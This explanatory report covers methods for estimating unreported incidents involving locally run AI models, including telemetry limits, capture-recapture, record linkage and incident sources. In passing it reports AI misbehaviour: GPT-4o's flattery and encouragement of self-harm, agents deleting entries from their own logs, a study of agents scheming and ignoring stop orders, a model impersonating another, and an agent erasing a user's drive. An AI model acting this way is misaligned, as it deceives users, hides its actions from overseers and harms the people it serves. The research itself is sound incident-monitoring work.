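# Estimating unreported AI incidents when models run locally without telemetry

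## Why developers cannot see what goes wrong on local models

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Journalists, regulators and public databases record some incidents, but others leave no public trace. Estimating the unreported ones means using existing reports to work out how many incidents probably took place in total. Epidemiologists face the same task with undiagnosed infections, as do drug regulators with side effects that patients don't mention. Most of the available methods come from fields like these.

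Unreported incidents are hardest to estimate for AI models that run locally, on a phone, laptop or server that the user controls. Some are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (the trained parameters that turn an input into an output) and run them on their own hardware. Others are on-device models, which run on the user's phone or computer, often as part of a product, whether or not their weights are public. In either case, the software may send no telemetry (usage or error data) to the model's developer, who then learns of a failure only if somebody notices it and makes it known.

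### What a hosting developer sees

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request and answer passes through those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which a company can monitor such a system: the hardware, the user's interactions, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company can log what it finds, filter content, flag abnormal activity or shut the system down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, adds that a host can also limit how often someone uses the model, investigate abuse and revoke access, but loses each of these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it.

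A host's records can also yield counts that individual reports never would. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve were individual cases, so the total must come mostly from entries that cover many users at once. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs on which to base such a statement.

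Even a developer that hosts its model cannot see everything, because logs record conversations but not what users do next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update of its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators identified excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm only after the release, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published, because the copies are on other people's machines.

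The literature is close to unanimous that developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models after they are downloaded. Casper and colleagues write that such models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, find "no centralized point" from which a developer could observe how people use, adapt or pass on its model. Their statement carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, releases open-weight models itself. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology at three workshops with more than 250 participants, one of whom described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The agreement includes papers with opposite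 policy conclusions, since *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* opposes releasing the weights of the most capable models, while Tse and colleagues set out conditions for releasing them.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can look for indirect signals by studying how people abuse comparable hosted models, examining modified copies that others have posted publicly, and sharing warnings with other companies. They acknowledge that these signals don't make up for the missing information. Hosted models may also be a poor basis for estimating the number of incidents on local ones. People may run a model at home because their data are sensitive or because they want the safeguards removed, so their incidents may differ in kind or frequency from those of the average chatbot user.

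### Four arrangements, four kinds of blindness

How much a developer can see depends on how the model reaches the user. Suppose a phone maker asks owners for permission to collect diagnostics from an on-device model, and a fifth of them agree. Multiplying the recorded failures by five would give the right total only if those owners use the model as the others do and run into the same problems. The records also contain only what the maker chose to collect. A crash generates an error entry, but a summary that reverses the meaning of a message registers as a completed task. Asking users directly is of limited help. A participant told Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

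When an open-weight model runs on private hardware, the developer receives no data from it. This attracts many users because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they can keep control of sensitive data instead of sending it to someone else's servers. Some of these machines have no network connection. The developer also does not know which version of the model is running, because users can switch off the filters that came with it or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The developer's tests before release therefore cannot make up for the missing data, because they measured the failure rate of the model as published, and an unknown share of users are running a modified one.

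When a third party, such as a cloud company, serves an open-weight model to customers over the internet, the logs belong to that company. Rao and colleagues report from earlier research that a developer does not know how its model is being used unless the firm deploying it monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. The firm may be unable to do so, because its logs can contain personal data that it may not lawfully share without consent, and it may have promised confidentiality to business customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests tracking the impact of open models through distribution channels because their developers may be badly placed to do it. It also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what AI developers disclose. Developers averaged 15% on downstream impact, their worst area. Third-party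 hosting is still the most promising of the local and semi-local arrangements for estimating incidents, because the host holds evidence that a regulator or a contract could require it to disclose.

In the last arrangement, an agent program runs on the user's computer, where it edits files, sends messages and executes commands, but it calls a hosted model to decide what to do. The host receives each request and returns the model's reply, but it has no record of the effects on the user's machine unless the program reports them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) examines how far such records can diverge from what an agent did. In one experiment, an agent worked through queues of office tickets and took 86% of its 1,283 actions through a batch tool, which ran a script of many operations in a single call. The agent's own trace and the log of the gateway between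 the agent and its tools contained the text of each script as one entry, with no entries for the individual operations. Similarly, a model's host has the script in its logs but no record of what each line did. A third record compared the system's state at the end of the shift and showed results, but this kind of record omits whatever the agent later overwrote or undid. Theodoro also cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes without being asked.

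### How one failure drops out of sight

In a hypothetical case, a small clinic runs a downloaded model on an office computer to summarize referral letters, so that patient data never leave the building. One summary omits a penicillin allergy. The error has to get through four stages before it can appear in anyone's statistics.

Somebody must notice that the summary left out the patient's penicillin allergy. The summary reads well, and nothing on the screen marks the omission. If a nurse checks the original letter and finds the allergy, the clinic has had a near miss. If the patient receives penicillin and feels only mildly ill, perhaps no one ever goes back to the letter.

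Somebody must then attribute the failure to the model. The staff may blame the colleague who filed the summary, and the program may show a software vendor's name without mentioning the model inside it. Identifying the exact model is harder still. Developers can train a model to give its name and version when asked, or embed a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in its weights, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning, merging two models, or quantization, which compresses a model to fit on smaller machines. Tests that infer which model a copy descends from do not yet handle merged models. A count of all incidents with local models requires only that someone recognize that a local model was involved, but a count for one developer's model also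 requires identifying that model.

The clinic must also report the incident to someone outside. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report a model's behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw few incentives to report anything. Other research they cite found that people don't report when it takes too much work or when they don't know they can. The clinic has another reason to stay silent, because a useful report would reveal both its own mistake and something about a patient, and it chose a local model to keep such information private.

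Finally, someone must add the report to a list that others can consult. Few laws require this for AI, and the public databases rely on press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues judge that these databases capture only a fraction of all AI harms and favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, reports the same weakness in its own data and adds that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented. Such lists are therefore unlikely to include a clinic's near miss with a model without a well-known brand.

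The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that people notice half of all failures like this one, attribute 40% of those to the model, and report a tenth of what they attribute, and that half of the reports end up on a list. The share recorded is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. For an incident in which somebody died, the four figures might be 90%, 80%, 50% and 80%, which gives about 29%. These percentages are made up, but in general, moderate losses at each stage leave very few incidents on the list, and grave incidents are far more likely to be recorded than minor ones. A list can therefore give a fair picture of deaths even if its picture of other incidents is poor.

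### The identity behind every count

The share that survives all four stages is the reporting fraction, which medical researchers also call completeness or sensitivity. It is one of three quantities that a raw number of reports mixes together. Mengesha and colleagues separate them as the propensity of people to observe and report incidents, the scale on which people use AI systems, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. Written as an equation:

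**recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting fraction**

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, counted in users, installations, sessions or tasks. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of that exposure. The equation holds exactly as long as all the terms refer to the same period and the same definition of an incident, and the list contains no duplicates and no false reports. It contains no theory about AI. Its use is to show how little a count reveals alone. Here are three situations that each produce 100 reports:

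| Uses of the model | Incident rate | True incidents | Reporting fraction | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Someone who has only the 100 reports cannot tell these situations apart, though the true number of incidents differs by a factor of 100 between the last two. An analyst who also learned that people had used the model ten million times could rule out the top row, but still would not know whether the model fails once in a thousand uses or once in a hundred thousand. To tell those two rows apart, the analyst would need evidence about the reporting fraction or a direct measurement of the incident rate. A developer that hosts its model can count its exposure and check a sample of its logs for failures, while the developer of a local model starts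 without knowing any of the three factors.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to estimate change over time instead of absolute numbers. If the reporting fraction stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out of the comparison. If reports then rise from 100 to 150 while use doubles, the rate of incidents per use has fallen by a quarter. The method's weakness is that it assumes a stable reporting fraction. Thousands of people can learn from coverage of a single lawsuit that a bad answer from a chatbot is something to report. If the reporting fraction had doubled over the same year, the true fall in the rate would be over 60%. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend that analysts give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or when experts reach no consensus.

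### Estimating what no list contains

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from two lists by using the overlap between them. Ecologists devised it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch carry the mark. With incidents, two separate lists replace the two catches. If one list has n1 entries, the other has n2, and m incidents appear on both, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m. Suppose a regulator's file holds 60 incidents, a public database holds 40, and 12 are on both. The estimate is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. The overlap is informative only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. If both lists had drawn on the same newspapers and shared 24 entries, the estimate would have dropped to 100, even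 though the actual number of incidents was the same.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The nearest application is Theodoro's, which estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of its logs. On a test system, the estimate worked under some conditions and failed under others, and its output did not show when it had failed. Theodoro lists earlier uses on AI, including an estimate of how complete a security audit by language models was and an estimate of the labeling errors found by language models acting as judges. In the labeling study, the margins of uncertainty were too wide to improve on a plain count. Mengesha and colleagues use two incident databases, but they treat the recorded harms as a minimum and do not use the overlap between the databases to estimate how many harms both missed.

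Researchers outside AI already apply the idea to incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) models deadly incidents at sea, using the death toll of each and the reporting systems that recorded it, to estimate how many incidents no system recorded and how many people died in them. This requires a set of distinct events and, for each event, the sources that reported it. AI incident lists do not come in that form. Their compilers use different inclusion criteria, and two entries about the same failure may share neither a date nor a model name.

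## Deciding what counts as one incident and matching reports of it

A two-list estimate uses the length of each list and the number of events that appear on both. To get these numbers, the analyst first has to write a case definition, the rule that decides which events count, and then work out which entries on different lists describe the same event. Two analysts who start from the same reports but make different choices can get totals that differ by a factor of two.

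### Two definitions of an incident

As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard".

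*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Under the OECD's definitions, a near miss is instead a hazard, in the same category as dangers that never came close to hurting anyone.

The choice of what counts as an incident can change the total considerably. The AI Incident Database's early classification of 100 incidents lists 41 that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear. A count of actual harms could therefore range from 41 to 85, depending on how many unclear cases it includes. Regulators' records may also differ, because OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards it covers.

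### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose settling these choices in advance by writing a monitoring question. It names a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to be counted) and a timeframe. They modeled it on the template that doctors use to frame a clinical question. For the clinic whose model left a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the question might be:

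*Among patients of outpatient clinics in Canada (subject) whose referral letters a locally run language model summarized (opportunity), how many received, or came close to receiving, a drug to which the letter recorded an allergy, because the summary left the allergy out (risk event), in calendar year 2026 (timeframe)?*

The wording counts patients, so a bad summary that nobody acts on is excluded. It also excludes patients of clinics that send their letters to a hosted chatbot, a patient in Ohio, and a Canadian patient harmed in January 2027 by a summary from December 2026.

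Mengesha and colleagues call an entry that meets only some of the four parts a partial match, and treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question is overspecified, or too narrow for the evidence. Here the usual partial match would be a missed-allergy report that mentions "an AI tool" but not where it ran. If most entries look like that, the analyst can drop the word "locally" from the question and estimate a larger total, or keep it and accept short lists.

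### Hard cases

In a possible near miss, a nurse spots the missing allergy before the patient takes the drug. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only when something independent of the system prevented the outcome. A bank employee stopping a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer qualifies, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually does not. The nurse is a borderline case because they also treat human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system. The event is a near miss if she reread the letter by chance, but if the clinic has a nurse check every summary against the letter, the check is arguably a built-in safeguard that worked. A workable rule is to count the event when a clinician had already prescribed the drug and something other than the routine check stopped it.

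**One faulty version that harms thousands.** Suppose a model release drops allergies whenever a letter lists them in a table, and 3,000 patients receive the wrong drug. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call this problem multiplicity. They describe a tension between recording a single umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each victim. Their database has done both, and its current guide allows a record for a whole campaign alongside records for particular events within it. That helps people who search the archive, but it would count some harms twice. The question above counts patients, so these are 3,000 incidents, each recorded with the model version in a separate field. A news story that reports "thousands" without describing any one patient cannot be matched to a specific incident, so it should stay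 off the lists, though the analyst can check the final estimate against it.

**A modified copy.** If the clinic's supplier fine-tuned the model before installing it, the incident still counts, since the question covers any locally run model. A question about one developer's model has to specify whether modified copies count. Including them and recording the modification as yes, no or unknown is safer than excluding them, because few reports give enough detail to tell which copies were modified. The model's name is little help, since Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name.

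Atherton and McGregor accept an incident even if nobody knows the exact model, as long as a source establishes that AI was involved. They tell editors not to guess the developer from its market share. Waiting for better information may not help, since Paeth and colleagues expect some technical facts to be lost permanently even where reporting is mandatory. To count all local incidents, an analyst can separate "confirmed local" from "possibly local" entries and run the estimate with and without the "possibly local" ones. An estimate of one developer's incidents will cover only those in which someone could have identified the model.

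### A closed population

The two-list formula assumes a closed population, meaning a fixed set of incidents that both lists had a chance to record. The lists must therefore cover the same period, place and kind of event. *Alzheimer's disease*, a French study that estimated how common the illness is in one area, sets the same conditions for lists of patients.

Comparing lists that cover different periods can inflate an estimate badly. Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter. One list records 30% of them from January to September, which makes 90 entries, and the other records 20% from April to December, which makes 60. The lists overlap only from April to September, and 12 incidents from those months appear on both. The formula gives 90 × 60 / 12 = 450, more than the 400 incidents of the whole year. Using only entries from the six shared months gives 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, the correct total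 for those months.

The kind of event matters in the same way. Suppose a regulator's file has 120 incidents and a public database has 80, with 24 on both. The formula gives 120 × 80 / 24 = 400. If the regulator accepts only actual harm and 20 of the database's entries are near misses, those 20 could not have matched anything in the regulator's file, and the estimate for actual harm should be 120 × 60 / 24 = 300. The original estimate of 400 can also be too low for harms and near misses together. If the database catches one near miss in fifty, there were 1,000 near misses alone. The remedy is to restrict both lists to the kinds of event they both cover before counting the overlap.

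Dates also need a rule, because an incident that happens in November 2026 but reaches the newspapers in March 2027 falls in different years depending on whether a list uses the date of the event or of the article. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date harm first occurred, and use the publication date only as a last resort. An analyst who applies this order to every list must also wait some months after the period ends for late reports.

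### Composite entries and duplicates

Some entries are composite narratives, which are news stories about a trend rather than a single event. A story about chatbots giving dangerous advice, for example, may mention several cases or none in particular. Others repeat an event already on the list. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for one type of chatbot harm in 2025, they found 77 full matches. After they removed composites and duplicates, three individual cases remained.

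Many of the duplicates come from the way the monitor groups articles. It adds news stories to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident often continues for months or years. A lawsuit over the clinic's error could therefore be listed as a new incident.

Such entries usually push the estimate up, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If 20 of the regulator's 120 entries are composites or repeats, and none of them matches anything in the database, the file holds 100 incidents and the estimate should be 333 instead of 400. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* cites the general result that false cases on one list inflate the total by the inverse of the share of entries that are genuine.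 Here that share is 100/120, so the total is inflated by a factor of 1.2. Repeats can also lower the estimate, if the analyst counts two entries for one shared incident as two matches.

A composite story can be split into its separate cases. Any case with its own date, place and victim becomes a record, and the rest of the story is dropped. Duplicates are harder to handle, because merging reports too readily can combine separate incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI agents' misbehavior as reported on social media, started from 895 reports. It grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough, and finally reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. The paper acknowledges that this procedure can miss duplicates and can merge separate incidents. Wrongly merging incidents is a serious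 risk with a popular local model, because if the same program deletes two strangers' files in the same month, they will describe it in much the same words.

### Linking reports that share no identifier

Record linkage means deciding which entries on different lists describe the same incident. AI incident reports have no common case number that would make this trivial. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) divides the work into four stages: aligning the fields, blocking, linking and merging. Each list should be free of duplicates before record linkage begins, as *Linking health survey data with health insurance data* recommends.

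The analyst converts both lists to a common set of fields. This takes some work even for public databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with another collection, AIAAIC, and found that their data structures differ. The most useful fields distinguish one event from another, such as the date, town, type of organization, victim's age and sex, drug or file involved, and outcome. Standard forms don't always include these. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* gives four examples of the mandatory ones: a description, the type of harm, its severity, and the AI system's connection to the incident. Hundreds of missed-allergy incidents would have identical entries for all four except the free-text description.

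Lists of 120 and 80 entries contain 9,600 possible pairs. Blocking reduces the work by comparing only entries that agree on some field. If incidents are spread evenly over the year, comparing only those from the same month leaves about 800 pairs. But if one report in a true pair gives the wrong month, the pair is missed because, as Binette and Steorts explain, simple blocking treats the chosen fields as free of error. A second pass that blocks on town instead of month would recover some of these pairs. The model's name is a poor choice for blocking local incidents because many reports omit it or get it wrong.

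**Scoring.** The simplest rule links two entries only if they agree on every field. This misses a lot. In *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence*, a study of drug users in England, 21.7% of the people found in both treatment and prison records were possible matches and not exact ones. The usual alternative, which *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) traces to Fellegi and Sunter in 1969, gives each pair a weight. For each field, the analyst estimates how often the observed result occurs among true pairs and among unrelated pairs, and divides one by the other. With invented percentages, one pair might look like this:

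| Field | Result | Among true pairs | Among unrelated pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Same | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Date | Within a week | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Region | Same | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Model name | Different | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

The ratios multiply to 1,620. If only 24 of the 9,600 pairs are true, the odds against any given pair start at 399 to 1, and the evidence brings them to about 4 to 1 in favor, a probability of 80%. Without the region, the probability would be 18%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the fields are unrelated within each group of pairs. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes that assumption as restrictive and a possible source of bias.

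Software can also compare the reports' full text. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained a program to match new reports to incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correct incident was among its top three suggestions 98% of the time when it had the title and description, and 77% of the time when it had only the title. Every report in the test belonged to a known incident, so the result does not show how well the program would recognize a report that has no match, which is the case for most entries in capture-recapture.

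*Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) describes Fellegi and Sunter's method, which sorts pairs of records into matches, non-matches and an undecided group that goes to human reviewers. Reviewers may end up doing much of the linking. In *Evaluation of the national surveillance system for invasive meningococcal disease, Italy, 2015–2018*, the automatic round matched 260 cases between surveillance and hospital records, and people matched another 212 by hand. Reviewers should not know how their decisions affect the estimate. After the review, the analyst merges each linked pair into one record and keeps any conflicting details in case someone later questions the link.

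**Privacy.** The details that link records best also identify people. *Alzheimer's disease* used names, dates of birth and zip codes, under a protocol that an ethics committee had approved. Public AI databases rightly hold much less. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a private victim's name when it adds nothing to the account. Because the formula needs only three counts, a regulator and a hospital network could give their files to a trusted intermediary that links the records and releases only those counts. The clinic would still have to report the incident to the regulator or the hospital network.

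### What linkage errors do to the total

Dasylva and colleagues distinguish two errors. A missed match leaves two reports of one incident unlinked, and a false match links reports of different incidents. A missed match makes the lists look less complete than they are and raises the estimated total, while a false match lowers it. If the lists of 120 and 80 entries are clean and truly share 24 incidents, the results are:

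| True matches found | False matches | Links counted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 400 |
| 18 | 0 | 18 | 533 |
| 24 | 6 | 30 | 320 |
| 18 | 6 | 24 | 400 |

Six errors in either direction move the total by 80 or more. In the last row, the two kinds of error cancel out, and the estimate is right by luck. The analyst can't tell the last row from the first because only the number of links is visible. Linkage is also a problem with machine records. In one of Theodoro's test environments, the stated interval contained the true number only 40% of the time when the logs were matched by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier.

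A study of road deaths in Malawi's Lilongwe district shows how much the matching rule can change an estimate. Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012), in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, compared 97 deaths recorded by a hospital with 143 recorded by the police, without names to link them. They accepted a match if sex, age within five years, type of injury, location and time within three hours all agreed, and allowed one of these to be missing. They found 36 matches and estimated 380 deaths. But the hospital had no age for 46 of its 97 victims, many of whom arrived dead and unidentified. Requiring age to match more than doubled the estimated death rate. Allowing for differences in how the two sources recorded men and women, drivers and pedestrians, or larger and smaller accidents only moved the estimate to between 364 and 396 deaths.

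An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them. Precision is the share of links that are true, and recall is the share of true matches that the linkage found. The true overlap is the number of links multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With 18 links, perfect precision and 75% recall, it is 18 / 0.75 = 24, which restores the estimate of 400. Statisticians can measure the error rates with a rematch study, in which they link a sample of records again more carefully. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) offers a corrected estimator whose variance formula can help decide how large that sample should be. With so few links, though, the correction is uncertain. If recall could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the corrected total ranges from 320 to 480.

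When reports of local-model incidents omit dates or model names, analysts can miss true matches. They can also match separate incidents by mistake when one popular model fails repeatedly in nearly the same way. Analysts should at least link the lists twice, once under a strict rule and once under a lenient one, and publish both totals. If the reports are too vague for reviewers to decide most of the plausible pairs, the overlap is unknown and the analyst should give no estimate.

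## Where reports of local-model incidents can be found

Nobody appears to keep a public list of incidents with locally run models. An analyst who wants two or more lists to link has to extract them from sources built for other purposes: incident databases, social media, bug reports, complaints, court files and reports to regulators. Different people report to each source, each source misses different incidents, and few entries show where the model ran.

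### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept submissions from anyone, and their editors decide which to publish. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard of submitters that the database uses to attract more reports. Both collections still depend mainly on press coverage.

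Companies contribute very few incident reports. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would share their own records, but a company that documents harm creates evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers can demand in court (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). A clinic that wrote up its own missed allergy would run the same risk.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked at how people discovered 480 of the database's incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The split is approximate because the coding was automated and relied partly on keywords. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many problems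 that companies find and fix before anyone else notices.

The OECD assembles its monitor automatically. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep those that describe an incident or a hazard. The documentation lists the number kept as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Another model writes each entry's summary and metadata from three articles, preferably from each country's higher-ranked outlets. The OECD does not verify the articles, and its form for direct submissions is still in development.

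*Whose Risks Count?* pooled all three collections in September 2026 and, after merging records of the same event, had 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. Some incidents surfaced slowly. Where both dates were available, the date on the record was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after it for a quarter of the incidents. A count for 2026 could therefore keep growing into 2028.

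An entry rarely shows whether the model ran locally. The AI Incident Database has fields for the system's developer and deployer, and the OECD's metadata include the country, the industry and the people affected, but none of these fields identifies the machine that ran the model. The AI Incident Database also hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to every entry, so an analyst cannot reliably filter by type of technology. Of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse in *Whose Risks Count?*, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. Some of the fraud and deepfakes among them may well have come from open-weight models, but an analyst would have to read the underlying articles to find out, and the journalists may not have known.

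### Posts on X

*Scheming in the wild* collected incidents of scheming directly from users instead of from the press. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer intended, but it also counted related behavior, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop. The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

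The search returned 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420 along with their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

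Two human reviewers scored 52 posts to check the model. It agreed with their consensus slightly more (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.70). The 0.77 is probably too high, because the researchers picked Opus 4.6 as the best of nine models on those same posts. The check also could not measure how many incidents the search terms had missed.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say this could reflect wider use of agents, a change in what people report or a change in the models' behavior. All three factors affect every raw count, and the posts alone are not enough to separate them.

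The researchers conclude that the true rate of incidents is "almost certainly higher" than their data suggest, because many users never post about odd behavior, some work under confidentiality rules, and others do not recognize what they have seen. X also overrepresents technology professionals. The researchers add that nobody can determine how much higher the rate is without developers' internal monitoring data. Developers have no such data for local models.

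The search was also less likely to find incidents with local models, because links to shared conversations come from hosted chatbots and a local incident could enter only as a screenshot. Most of the published examples involve hosted products such as Claude and Gemini. One possible exception is an agent running Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that passed itself off as Claude Opus for seven hours. Moonshot both publishes Kimi's weights and serves the model online, and the summary of the incident does not show which version the user had. In another case, Google's coding program Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive when asked to clear a cache. The damage was local, but the program relies on a hosted model, so a count of incidents with locally run models would exclude it.

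The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. A two-list formula would produce a very large total from such a small overlap, but it doesn't suit these two sources because they cover different kinds of event. Many of the posts describe behavior that harmed nobody. The scoring also penalized mundane errors, so it would have excluded a summary that left out an allergy.

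### Bug reports, complaints and court files

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When a model runs on a private machine, nearly every report has to come from a person.

People who run models themselves often report faults to the software's developers. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, which run open-weight models on ordinary computers, have public issue trackers on GitHub. Hugging Face, a large site for downloading models, has discussion pages for individual models. Entries on these sites often show that the model ran locally, because a useful bug report includes the software version, the hardware and the exact model file.

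Issue trackers have other weaknesses. Most reporters have technical skills, and they tend to write about crashes, slow performance and garbled output. The clinic's staff would have no bug to report, because the program ran normally and produced a readable summary. Dozens of users with the same problem can also comment on a single issue, so the number of issues is not the number of incidents. McGregor calls bug reports and user complaints "incident analogues", which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as harm. An analyst would have to read each one and apply the case definition. *Scheming in the wild* suggests extending its search to GitHub and Reddit.

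Consumer complaints are a source of reports from the wider public. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects data on dangerous products, but McGregor notes that software has never faced that kind of scrutiny. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would open a path to federal reporting of AI incidents. Someone who complains about an app probably knows its name but not which model it uses or where the model runs. Someone who downloaded a free model may have no seller to complain to.

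Court files can be much more detailed. A court can order the parties to produce records from their computers, which might establish which model ran and where. But few incidents lead to a lawsuit, because suing is expensive and requires a defendant who can pay. The clinic's patient would probably sue the clinic for malpractice, and the complaint might not mention a model. The AI cases McGregor discusses involve companies with hosted products, such as OpenAI and Character.AI.

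### Who must report to regulators

Laws in the EU and California require some AI companies to report incidents, and a New York law will do so from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act sets two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which deals with serious incidents in Commitment 9, to show that they comply with Article 55.

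| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authorities |
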